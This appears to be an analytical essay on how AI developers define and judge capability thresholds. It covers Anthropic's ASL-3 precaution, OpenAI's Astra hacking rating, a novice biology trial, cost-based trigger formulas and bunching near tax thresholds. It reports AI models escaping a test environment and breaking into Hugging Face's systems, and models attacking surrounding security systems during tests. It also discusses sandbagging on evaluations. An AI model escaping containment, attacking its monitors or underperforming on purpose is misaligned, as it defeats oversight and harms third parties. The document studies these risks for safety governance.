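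OpenAI divides the making of a biological weapon into five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Its experts write questions for each stage, such as how to fix a laboratory procedure that has gone wrong. OpenAI also tests whether a model can use the relevant tools directly, for instance to order materials online. Google looks for the main ways a model could cause severe harm and defines each threshold as the minimum set of abilities a model would need to do so.

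What counts as evidence depends on the threat model. A written exam is a fair test of how much a model would help novices if they fail mainly because they don't know enough, but it is nearly irrelevant if they fail because they contaminate their cell cultures. Two companies could apply the same threshold wording to the same model in good faith and reach different findings because they disagree about what stops attackers.

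The companies also differ in how much they decide before testing. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" in advance, which are scores on automated tests that it counts as a sign that a model may have crossed a capability threshold. Google's "alert thresholds" serve a similar purpose and are meant to be reached early, leaving a margin before the capability threshold itself. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which tests will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold.

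### Getting the model to do its best

A low score can mean that a model lacks an ability or that the testers failed to bring it out. Bringing out an ability, called elicitation, matters more for dangerous abilities than for most others, because a determined attacker may spend months on what the testers tried for a week.

OpenAI tests a version of the model that rarely refuses, using its most capable settings and the best available scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and lets it work through long tasks. If the company plans to publish the weights, it should also test what further training could add, since outsiders will be able to do that training themselves. It treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. If a model sandbags, performing worse in a test than it would in real use, OpenAI would either find a method that overcomes the problem or assume a cautious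 upper limit for the model's true score.

The RNA test of Mythos 5.1 shows how elicitation can affect a finding. The human participants had at most two to three hours, while the model had up to two hours of tool use, access to a graphics chip and one million tokens. The LessWrong reviewers priced those tokens at $50, put the wage of a suitable scientist at $150 to $250 an hour, and estimated that the humans had between two and ten times the model's resources. The score may understate what Mythos 5.1 can do, because a larger budget might have raised it. The reviewers asked Anthropic to give the model a larger budget or to publish how its score changed as the budget grew.

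The second request seems more useful. If the score levels off before the budget runs out, an attacker who spent more probably wouldn't achieve much more. If the score is still rising at that point, it reflects the size of the budget as much as the model's capability.

Google can more easily judge whether a model has crossed a threshold for AI research than one for weapons. Outsiders might put far more effort than Google into extracting help with weapons, but Google doesn't expect any of them to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does. It can therefore consider how much its models have sped up its own work, as well as their test scores.

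### Who reads the results

At OpenAI, staff collect the automated results in a report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee. The group can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it hasn't, or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an assessment by outside experts. Only the scoring works like a rule, because the group's decision reflects the indicative scores but also "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

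Google has a similar step, which also allows it to change the alert threshold. When a model reaches that threshold, the company assesses how close the model is to the full one, and it may make the change if it decides that the model is still far away and the risk is acceptable. This is reasonable if the alert threshold was set too low, and Google acknowledges that its assessments involve "some level of subjective analysis". But the people who decide that an alert was premature work for the company it would slow down. They could keep changing the threshold and still believe in it, just as Schauer's restaurant manager could admit one quiet dog after another and still believe in the no-dogs rule.

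Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer make the final determination on the company's regular risk reports. The officer also approves decisions to develop or release a model and interprets the policy where its wording is unclear. Google refers only to "the appropriate governance function".

Much of the evidence these people receive is itself opinion. By the LessWrong reviewers' count, perhaps fewer than ten experts contributed to the Mythos 5.1 finding, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. In a group that small, replacing one expert could change the overall impression. The reviewers nonetheless agreed with Anthropic that the model probably fell short of the threshold. They objected more strongly that nobody had independently checked the biological and chemical findings, even though Anthropic had given outsiders an early version of the model to study other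 risks.

### The zone of ambiguity

For several years, developers could use quick tests to show that a model hadn't crossed a biological threshold. A model that couldn't answer basic questions about growing viruses couldn't guide a novice through the process. Anthropic reports that its models now pass most of the tests it can run quickly and easily, so it can no longer make a strong case that the risk is low. Passing them isn't a strong case that the risk is high either, since a model may answer the questions correctly and still be of little help in the lab. The company calls this position a "zone of ambiguity".

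A hypothetical example shows why the tests lost their value. Suppose a new model has a 30% chance of being above the threshold before it is tested, and every model above the threshold passes a quick biology test. How much a pass raises that 30% depends on the share of models below the threshold that also pass.

| Share of models below the threshold that pass | Chance that a model is above it, after a pass | Chance after a fail |
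|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 0% |
| 50% | 46% | 0% |
| 90% | 32% | 0% |

A pass is strong evidence that a model is dangerous only while few harmless models can pass. Once nearly all of them can, a pass raises the estimated probability of danger from 30% to 32%, which hardly justifies running the test. A fail would still be reassuring, but capable models no longer fail. Harder tests can restore some of the gap in pass rates between dangerous and harmless models for a while, until general progress lets harmless models pass those too.

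Anthropic had the same difficulty with AI research. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its AI research threshold at the time, but acknowledged that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

It is easier to show that a model has crossed a threshold for hacking than one for biological weapons. A working attack on well-protected software is direct evidence of the ability, while there is no safe equivalent for a biological weapon. OpenAI went from being unable to rule out that Astra had reached its Critical threshold for hacking to a firm finding in under four weeks.

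When Anthropic has been unsure whether a model crossed a threshold, it has applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. It had also hoped that evidence of a crossing would persuade governments and competitors to act as well, but by its own account, its case to them is weak when it can only say that it isn't sure.

### A trial with 153 novices

One way to assess whether a model has crossed a capability threshold is to test whether it helps people with laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The study randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

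The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in summer 2025. They worked alone on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus in place of a dangerous one. The researchers gave them goals and safety training but no instructions, and they had to choose their materials from a stock list that included irrelevant ones. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. The assessors did not know which group each participant was in.

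The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Only nine people did.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.79 | 95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | *P* = 0.059 |
| Growing cells, among those who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 | *P* = 0.025 |
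| A "typical" task, estimated from all the tasks together | | | 1.42 | 95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62 |

The first row shows no significant difference, but its interval is so wide that the data are consistent with anything from the model cutting a novice's chance of success by three quarters to more than doubling it. By the usual formula, a trial would need about 500 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6%.

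Other measures favoured the AI group. Its members got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked and grew cells successfully about six days sooner. Combining all the results gives an estimated chance of about 86% that AI provides some benefit on a typical task. The researchers chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the measure they had registered in advance.

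Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, the AI users came to think the models had helped them less, while those without AI grew more convinced that a model would have helped. The models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often produced wrong sequences and reagents for the DNA work.

Whether these models "significantly help" people with a basic technical background depends on how one reads Anthropic's phrase. If it means a large rise in the number of people who finish, the trial did not find one. But the models probably did help significantly if a 40% increase in success at each task is enough, given how bad the harm could be. A larger trial would narrow the interval, but Anthropic would still have to decide how much help crosses the threshold.

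Anthropic says it supported "an extensive wet-lab trial" whose results "remain ambiguous", but does not name it. It may be the trial that Hong and colleagues published six days earlier, which included Anthropic's models and had results that fit the word "ambiguous", though this is a guess. Anthropic's other complaint about such studies certainly applies to the Hong trial, because participants used models from mid-2025 and more powerful ones were available by the time the paper came out. Such a trial can show where an old model stood relative to a threshold, but the company needs to decide about the next model.

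### Thresholds that are scores

Some companies avoid vague wording by using a test score as the threshold. In its August 2025 framework, xAI committed to releasing a model only if it answered fewer than one in 20 restricted questions on subjects such as biological weapons. The model's answers also had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model under pressure will contradict what it otherwise appears to believe.

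Anyone with the questions and the model could check either number and would get nearly the same result as xAI. In Diver's terms, these thresholds are transparent and accessible but weak on congruence, the fit between a rule and its purpose.

The first score measures whether a model refuses. A model that knows nothing about viruses and one that knows as much as a professor can both refuse 97% of the questions. If someone steals the weights and trains the refusals away, the first is still harmless and the second is not. The score also treats each question as a single attempt, whereas an attacker can rephrase. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting an answer, 20 attempts would succeed at least once 64% of the time. (Real attempts aren't independent, so the true figure could be higher or lower.)

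A score that measures ability has different problems. The model may have seen the answers in training, as OpenAI feared when Astra answered every question on one benchmark correctly. Developers can also train for a test whose contents they know. Biology benchmarks also leave out most of what happens in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues point out that leading models already outperformed experts on written tests of planning and troubleshooting when their trial found no significant gain in completed laboratory work.

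OpenAI has since suggested a much more general score. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an article on the website ai-today.org, the company would use perplexity, together with other tests, to judge when a model has reached a threshold that all developers share. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

Perplexity = exp(−average of ln *p*)

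Here *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that came next. If *p* is always one in eight, the model's perplexity is 8, the same as if it were choosing at random among eight equally likely tokens. A lower perplexity means better predictions. The proposal does not specify an exact threshold.

A perplexity threshold would catch efficient models missed by compute thresholds, because perplexity measures how well a trained model predicts text, not how much computing went into training it. Companies would have to agree on a secret set of test texts and on how to compare models that divide text into tokens differently, which seems manageable. But perplexity doesn't distinguish between kinds of ability. A model's score could improve because it got better at predicting legal contracts, while a small model trained mostly on virology could be dangerous despite a mediocre score. Perplexity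 therefore seems most suitable as a first filter, as compute does.

### Who can predict the finding

The developer is in the best position to predict whether a model will be found to have crossed a threshold. It sees test results during training, knows how its staff have read the wording before, and can prepare early. OpenAI, for example, commits to starting work on safeguards once a model appears likely to cross a threshold, before any formal decision. A developer can't be sure how capable its next model will be, but it has more control over the wording than the taxpayer Gaines-Cooper had over "distinct break". Anthropic can decide for itself what "functionally substitute" means.

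A company can read a rival's published text but can't infer much about its own models from the rival's findings, because the two use different baselines and imagine different attackers. The research thresholds also depend on each company's staff. Anthropic asks whether a model could replace its own researchers and Google asks about its own teams, so the same model could cross the threshold first at the company with weaker staff.

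A regulator with access to the records could check whether a company ran the tests it described and gave the model a fair budget, but would have more difficulty checking the conclusion. The LessWrong review is some evidence that different observers sometimes agree, as the British government had hoped, but it is weak evidence because the reviewers already knew Anthropic's answer and saw only what the company had published. A better test, following Diver's suggestion for regulations, would be to give separate panels the full evidence on several models, without the company's conclusions, and count how often they agree.

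The public is least able to predict when a model will be found to have crossed a threshold. Developers usually explain their findings in a system card, a document on a model's tests and risks that they publish with the model. A company that makes DNA to order, for example, might want to tighten its screening before AI models can stand in for weapons specialists, but it can't see the tests in progress or work out from the published thresholds when that will happen. Its most useful warning so far may be Anthropic's remark that Mythos 5 was a less clear case than the models before it.

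## Where to set a trigger when the evidence is uncertain

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its staff had to choose safeguards without knowing whether the model could give a novice significant help with a weapon. Safeguards that were too weak or too strict would both do some harm, and how sure the staff needed to be about the model's abilities depended on how much worse one mistake was than the other.

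### Weighing the two errors

Suppose a company thinks there is a probability *p* that its new model is dangerous. If it adds safeguards and the model is harmless, it wastes *C*<sub>1</sub>. If it leaves them off and the model is dangerous, the loss is *C*<sub>2</sub>. The expected cost of adding safeguards is (1 − *p*) × *C*<sub>1</sub>, and the expected cost of leaving them off is *p* × *C*<sub>2</sub>. Adding them is cheaper when

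*p* > *C*<sub>1</sub> / (*C*<sub>1</sub> + *C*<sub>2</sub>)

If failing to safeguard a dangerous model is 50 times as bad as safeguarding a harmless one, the company should add safeguards whenever it thinks the chance that a model is dangerous exceeds 1/51, or about 2%. This includes some models that it thinks are very probably harmless.

The trigger should be higher when the response costs more. Suppose the company's only option is to pause work on the model, and a pause costs ten times as much as the safeguards. The trigger rises to 10/(10 + 50), or about 17%, so a 5% chance that the model is dangerous would justify safeguards but not a pause.

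| Cost of a miss, compared with needless safeguards | Add safeguards above | Pause above |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 9% | 50% |
| 50 times | 2% | 17% |
| 1,000 times | 0.1% | 1% |

A company can usually choose between adding safeguards and pausing. If the safeguards would prevent four fifths of the harm, a pause can only prevent the remaining fifth. In the 50-times case, pausing then costs 9 more than adding safeguards and prevents a further loss of 10, so the trigger for a pause is 9/19, or about 47%. A company with no working safeguards should pause much sooner. Anthropic made roughly this commitment in 2023, when it promised to stop if its models advanced faster than its protections.

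The formula also makes poor evidence less of a problem. In the earlier example, passing an easy biology test raised the chance that a model was above the threshold from 30% to only 32%. A company with a 2% trigger didn't need the test, because the chance was already well above 2%.

### The costs are guesses

Nobody knows the value of *C*<sub>2</sub>. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) acknowledges that the company could not confidently quantify the risk of a catastrophe or the expected damage from one.

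The trigger depends heavily on how likely an unprotected dangerous model is to cause a catastrophe. Suppose safeguards cost $2 million and a catastrophe would cost $100 billion. If the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000, *C*<sub>2</sub> is $100 million and the trigger is about 2%. The trigger falls to 0.2% if the chance is 1 in 100, and rises to 67% if it is 1 in 100,000. There are no data to choose between these probabilities of catastrophe, and sensible people could hold any of them.

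The harm may also have no obvious upper limit, for instance if it includes human extinction. As *C*<sub>2</sub> grows without limit, the trigger falls to zero, and following the formula would mean taking every possible precaution for every model, including a permanent halt. Hardly anyone would do that for a model that corrects spelling, so people who use the formula have to cap the harm, and the trigger then depends largely on the cap they choose.

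Anthropic did not use a number. It interpreted its standard as requiring it to identify the most likely ways its models could help someone obtain such a weapon and to put significant obstacles in the way. It rejected a stricter reading, under which safeguards would have to work 100% of the time, because the burden would be out of proportion to the benefits. Anthropic was still comparing *C*<sub>1</sub> with *C*<sub>2</sub>, but it gave no figures that an outsider could dispute.

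The trigger also depends on whose losses the company counts. A developer pays for most of its own safeguards, while the victims of an attack would bear most of the harm. If it counts only a fifth of *C*<sub>2</sub> in the 50-times case, its trigger rises from 2% to 9%. Caution can also harm outsiders. OpenAI argues that models with strong hacking skills should help defenders find flaws before attackers do. If so, delaying such a model leaves some flaws open for longer.

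The direction of the adjustments still holds despite this uncertainty. If classifiers become cheaper to run, the trigger for using them should be lower, even if nobody can say exactly where it should have been before.

### Noisy tests and safety margins

So far we have assumed that the company has a probability to work with. In practice it has test scores, which scatter around a model's true ability. To allow for this, it can set its trigger below the actual threshold.

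In this example, models become dangerous at 60 on a scale of hacking skill. The test's error has a standard deviation of 5 points, so about two thirds of results fall within 5 points of the model's true skill. A regulator tests 100 models. Ten are dangerous, with a true skill of 62, and ninety are harmless, with a true skill of 52. The table shows the average results for three triggers. Costs are in units of *C*<sub>1</sub>, and a miss again costs 50.

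| Trigger | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models caught | Total cost if the consequence is safeguards | Total cost if it is a pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (no margin) | 3.4 of 10 | 4.9 of 90 | 177 | 222 |
| 55 | 0.8 of 10 | 24.7 of 90 | 65 | 287 |
| 50 | 0.1 of 10 | 59.0 of 90 | 63 | 594 |

With no margin, the test misses about a third of the dangerous models. A margin of 5 points cuts the misses by three quarters but flags five times as many harmless models. That tradeoff is worthwhile if the trigger requires safeguards, but not if it requires a pause. Widening the margin to 10 points adds almost no further benefit when safeguards are required and doubles the burden of pausing.

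A better test helps more than any of these adjustments. If the standard deviation were 2.5 points and the trigger 57, the regulator would miss 0.2 dangerous models and catch 2 harmless ones, for a total loss of 13 with safeguards or 32 with pauses.

Google's alert thresholds are a margin of this kind. A margin also gives some protection when testers fail to bring out a model's full ability, which makes their scores too low on average. How wide the margin needs to be depends on the size of that error, which the testers don't know.

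### What "cannot rule out" means

In 2025, Anthropic's policy set a margin in words rather than numbers. It required stronger safeguards if a model reached a capability threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was "sufficiently far below" the threshold, so uncertainty was a reason to apply safeguards. OpenAI used similar language about Astra the following year.

Lawyers would call this a reversal of the burden of proof. Normally the party that wants a court to act has to prove its case and loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. Legislators sometimes reverse that burden for dangerous products. A company that wants to sell a new medicine must show that the medicine is safe and effective, and can't sell it if the trials are inconclusive.

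The precautionary principle in environmental law is similar but milder. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty should not be a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Because the measures must be cost-effective, the principle supports cheap steps on weak evidence and leaves expensive ones open to argument, much as the formula does. Stricter versions forbid an activity until someone proves it safe, and they have the same problem as an unlimited *C*<sub>2</sub>.

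Competitors who agree to fix prices break American antitrust law "per se", which means that a court will not consider whether their prices were reasonable. Judges accept a few wrong results because such agreements are nearly always harmful and a full inquiry into each would be expensive. When a practice is often harmless, they weigh its effects case by case. In 2007 the US Supreme Court moved agreements on minimum resale prices from the per se rule to case-by-case review, 96 years after condemning them, because it had come to think that some of them helped competition.

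But a per se rule removes only the argument about harm, and the prosecutor must still prove that the competitors made the agreement. A company that acts because it "cannot rule out" a capability has not established the basic fact that the model has the capability. The nearest thing to a per se rule in AI is California's compute threshold, which a developer cannot rebut. Anthropic's approach was more like the licensing of medicines, since Anthropic could remove the safeguards if better evidence showed that the model lacked the capability.

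The phrase is weak because nobody can rule anything out completely. It needs an implied probability, and neither company has published one. If the right figure is 2%, then among 50 models that each had a 2% chance of being dangerous, about 49 would turn out not to be dangerous, and the company would still have been right to protect all 50. An outsider who saw only the 49 might conclude that the company was too cautious or was exaggerating what its models could do.

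### Anthropic's precaution of May 2025

Before Opus 4, Anthropic ran all its models under AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2), which included training them to refuse dangerous requests and protecting their weights from opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 is meant to withstand persistent attempts to bypass the safeguards and attempts by sophisticated criminals to steal the weights.

According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was far enough below the weapons threshold to need only ASL-2 protections, but it had improved on some of the related tests. Anthropic therefore decided to give its next leading model the stronger ASL-3 protections whether or not it turned out to need them. The company wanted the protections ready in advance and expected to need practice with them.

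Opus 4 then did clearly better than its predecessor on some of the tests. Some outside experts reported that it performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tested before. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model from the same generation, improved less and stayed well below the threshold. Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold but could no longer rule it out. It activated ASL-3, determined that the model did not need the stricter ASL-4, and kept the option of returning to ASL-2.

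The main new safeguard for users was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that check requests and answers in real time and block a narrow range of harmful material, at first only on biological weapons. Vetted customers with a legitimate need could get exemptions. To protect the weights, the company used more than 100 security controls. One required two people to authorise access, and another limited how fast data could leave its systems, so that copying out a large model's weights would take a long time.

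Anthropic expected the classifiers to block some harmless requests and to require a "moderate" amount of extra computing. It has not published a total cost. In February 2026 it called the burden on its operations reasonable and counted the exercise as a success because the policy had led it to build better classifiers.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post published the same day by an employee who led the rewriting of the policy, gives a more candid account. Much of the burden was staff time and attention. Teams across the company had to build the classifiers into its products, keep them running cheaply, deal with customers whose work the classifiers interrupted, decide on exemptions, and get partners who host the models to use the same protections. The author doubts that the company would have achieved such robust safeguards without the policy, but is "pretty uncertain" whether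 the safeguards were worth the effort. The author also worries that concentrating on theft of the weights may have drawn effort away from ordinary security, where many small improvements were overdue.

More than nine months after the activation, Anthropic was still in its "zone of ambiguity", unable to clear the model. According to the post, it also had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite a well-resourced randomised trial. (The post calls the trial's results forthcoming, so it was probably not the one with 153 novices, which was already out.) The option of returning to ASL-2 was therefore of little use. A presumption works much like a fixed rule if nobody can produce the evidence a company needs to rebut it.

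This may have been a false alarm for Opus 4 itself, but Anthropic now accepts that a later model, Mythos 5.1, can give a novice the kind of help the threshold describes, so the company would have needed the protections anyway. When abilities rise steadily, a false alarm about safeguards is often an early one, and *C*<sub>1</sub> is then the burden of having them some months too soon, minus the value of the practice. This makes a low trigger easier to defend, except for a company whose models have stopped improving.

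The post's author expected the next level up to require protection against state-backed attackers, and thought Anthropic could achieve this in time only by pausing development, perhaps for years, or by doing something nearly as drastic. Staff knew that finding a model had reached that level could badly damage the company. The author felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities, but does not think the company made unreasonable calls.

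In the formula, a burdensome consequence raises the trigger but doesn't change *p*. The post suggests that it may also lower the company's estimate of *p*, because the people making the estimate know what will follow from it. A very burdensome consequence can then produce more misses than the calculation allows for. The author also doubted that a pause by one company would persuade anyone while the evidence was so unclear, and thought others would mostly see it as crying wolf.

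### Astra, August to December 2026

OpenAI made its own "cannot rule out" decision on the night of 6 August 2026, after a few days of tests on Astra, and announced it the next day. Its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached only High, one level below Critical.

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. OpenAI imposed stricter controls, such as isolated test environments, tighter limits on network access and stronger protection for the weights, and paused only the work on Astra that did not yet meet them. This is close to what the formula recommends, since a pause prevents most harm where other safeguards are missing. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, thought it might be the first time a leading developer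 had slowed down because of what its own AI could do. She also quoted Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who was proud that the company was "erring on the side of caution".

The disruption caused by this decision is hard to separate from that caused by an accident in the preceding weeks. GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a slowdown in response to both the decision and the accident.

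| Measure | What prompted it | What it cost |
|---|---|---|
| Two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, including some for Astra | Mainly the Hugging Face incident | Two weeks of that training |
| Hold on the largest planned training run | Both | The run restarted on 28 August |
| Strictest security for all work on Astra | Mainly the possible Critical rating | A "significant number" of tasks still on hold on 18 August |
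| Monitoring whenever Astra used tools | The possible Critical rating | Roughly 20% on top of the computing it monitored, an estimate for OpenAI's monitoring in general |

OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research but gave no dollar figure. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold in September.

The monitoring also has a "cannot rule out" rule, on a smaller scale. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule is easy to justify because stopping one task disrupts little.

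OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, mainly because Astra had broken into well-protected software. Outside evidence was less clear-cut. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for hacking skills, compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on real software and hardware in its report *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The success rate rose from 14% with Sol to 63% with Astra on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Both models did slightly better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the labels are only a rough guide to difficulty. Neither model solved any of the most difficult challenges, labelled "Elite". Someone with only these results would have seen a large improvement but might not have been able to tell whether Astra met the Critical threshold.

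By September, OpenAI had also found that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests of attempts to trick a model into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, OpenAI gave models very hard tasks and watched whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the tests and Astra in none.

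Customers bore part of the burden after release. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it wanted in the long run, and initially limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that a false alarm might lead ChatGPT to ask a user to review an action, while a task run through OpenAI's programming interface would stop. These interruptions are a continuing *C*<sub>1</sub>, and OpenAI has not published how often they happen.

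Whether the August decision was right depends on what OpenAI had reason to believe at the time, not on the later confirmation. Anthropic's decision should be judged the same way, even though Anthropic has no answer. The confirmation does show how much less disruptive precaution is when a test can settle the question. OpenAI soon had its answer and could restart work under permanent safeguards. If hacking had been as hard to test as biology, OpenAI would have had to choose between pausing indefinitely and going ahead without knowing.

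The UK government's AI Security Institute also concluded that its test results supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes tests on a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. The institute had spent five months building the network, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every run. GPT-6 Astra broke into the network in all 11 runs that finished, with a median time of 42.6 hours and a median cost of $429. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with medians of 15.4 hours and $168.

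The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The institute had also switched off the models' safeguards, which is the right way to measure ability but doesn't show what a member of the public could do. Twelve successes in twelve runs imply, with 95% confidence, a success rate of at least 78% on this network. They are much weaker evidence about other networks, and OpenAI's threshold refers to hardened targets in general.

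Most of the experts quoted in *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns* (Muncaster, 2026) welcomed the slowdown in August, but Nick Mo, who runs a security company, said that models with published weights already had similar abilities and that criminals were using them. If so, holding Astra back would prevent little harm, *C*<sub>2</sub> would be small and the trigger should have been higher. GPT-5.6 Sol, until recently OpenAI's leading model, failed the institute's test, which makes it doubtful that freely available models could match Astra in August. But the institute had not yet tested other companies' models, so there is still no direct comparison between Astra and the models Mo described.

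## How firms and developers behave near a threshold

Developers know where a threshold is, and some may build or report their models differently because of it. A regulator who sets the threshold by weighing misses against false alarms tends to assume that it won't change the models. Economists have studied this behaviour for years among taxpayers and employers, who are numerous enough for it to be measured.

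### Why it can pay to stop short

A notch makes people worse off for going slightly past a line. Suppose crossing the line costs a fixed sum *F* and each unit beyond it earns *m*. Going *d* units past the line earns *m* × *d* and costs *F*, so it only pays if *d* is greater than *F*/*m*.

In a hypothetical country, firms with 50 or more employees must provide services that cost €20,000 a year. One firm makes €5,000 a year from each extra worker, so *F*/*m* is 4 workers. The firm compares each size with 49, the largest exempt size.

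| Employees | Extra profit compared with 49 | Cost of the duties | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | €5,000 | €20,000 | −€15,000 |
| 52 | €15,000 | €20,000 | −€5,000 |
| 53 | €20,000 | €20,000 | 0 |
| 56 | €35,000 | €20,000 | +€15,000 |

The firm should stay at 49 unless it can grow beyond 53.

Researchers can't see what each firm would have done without the threshold, but they can estimate how many firms there would have been at each size from the numbers well above and well below it. Suppose they estimate about 100 firms at each size around a threshold of 50 workers. If every firm with 50, 51 or 52 workers shrank to 49, there would be about 400 firms at 49 and none at the next three sizes. Economists call the excess at 49 bunching.

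An actual count might instead find 280 firms at 49 and 40 at each of the next three sizes. So 180 firms have moved, while 40% of those that would gain by moving haven't, perhaps because they don't know the rules or can't easily cut staff. Dividing 180 by 0.6 gives the 300 that would move if nothing held them back. (Some firms above 52 may move too, if their last few workers each bring in less than €5,000.)

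### Taxpayers in Pakistan and Britain

Kleven and Waseem developed this method in *Behavioral Responses to Notches* (2012) to study income tax in Pakistan. Most countries apply a higher tax rate only to income above a threshold, but Pakistan applied it to all of a person's income. A self-employed man who earned one rupee more than 300,000 paid an extra 2.5% of his whole income, about 7,500 rupees, and had to earn roughly 8,000 rupees more to make up the loss.

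Kleven and Waseem had every personal tax return for three tax years from 2006, about a million a year. Nearly 60% of self-employed people reported their income in exact thousands, and the tax thresholds were round numbers too, so rounding alone could make incomes cluster at a threshold. They therefore looked separately at people who didn't round. In the full sample, they compared the cluster at each threshold with the clusters at round numbers where the tax didn't change.

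Self-employed people bunched heavily just below the lines. Among those who didn't round their incomes, the excess just below a line was 16 to 44 times the number of people the researchers would have expected in a single narrow band of income there. Many others didn't respond. Anyone in the zone just above each line could have kept more by earning less, yet that zone still held 50% to 80% of the self-employed people who would have been there without the line, and about 90% of the wage earners. The researchers estimate that if nothing had held people back, bunching would have been two to five times as large among the self-employed and ten times as large among wage earners.

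These people were not especially sensitive to tax rates. A self-employed person who could keep 10% more of each extra rupee would earn only about 1% to 3% more. But earning a few thousand rupees above a notch adds more in tax than in income, so even people who respond little to tax rates have a reason to keep their income below the notch.

People who had filed a return before were less likely to land in the zone where they lost money. Waseem's *Essays on taxation in limited tax capacity environment*, which includes a later version of the study with a fourth year of records, reports that such mistakes slowly became rarer. A large AI developer has lawyers and tracks its compute, so it would probably behave like the experienced taxpayers.

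Britain has a notch in its value added tax (VAT). A business must register once its sales over 12 months pass a limit, £90,000 from April 2024, and it then charges the tax, usually at 20%, on all its later sales. If a hairdresser with £90,000 in annual sales can't raise her prices without losing customers, she owes a sixth of her takings, or £15,000 a year, less the tax she can reclaim on her supplies.

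*VAT Notches, Voluntary Registration, and Bunching* (Liu, Lockwood and colleagues, 2021) linked firms' VAT and corporation tax records and found that firms bunched below the VAT registration limit, but also that almost half the firms below it had registered voluntarily. Those firms tended to sell to other businesses, which can reclaim the tax, and to buy a lot of supplies on which they could reclaim it themselves. Some AI developers may likewise want to be above a threshold if their customers prefer a supplier that follows the stricter rules.

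### French firms at 50 employees

A French firm that reaches 50 employees must set up a works council, a health and safety committee and a profit-sharing plan, among other duties. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, estimated the cost of these duties from tax records, concentrating on about 200,000 manufacturers. The number of firms usually falls with size along a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales. In France, the line drops at 50 employees and continues at a lower level.

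They inferred from that drop that the duties act like a 2.3% tax on labour for firms above the line. The estimate ranged from 0.7% to 5.9% under other assumptions about how quickly a firm's returns diminish as it grows. Crossing the line added a fixed cost of only about a fifth of one worker's annual wage, and most of the total cost rose with the number of workers.

Firms also seemed reluctant to grow past 49 employees. About 12% of firms stayed at exactly 49 employees for two years running, compared with 4% at 47. Firms just below the threshold were unusually productive, which suggests that some of them would otherwise have grown. Garicano and his co-authors estimate the loss to the economy at 3.4% of GDP, mainly through unemployment, because French wages can't easily fall to absorb the cost. With fully flexible wages, the loss would be 1.3%.

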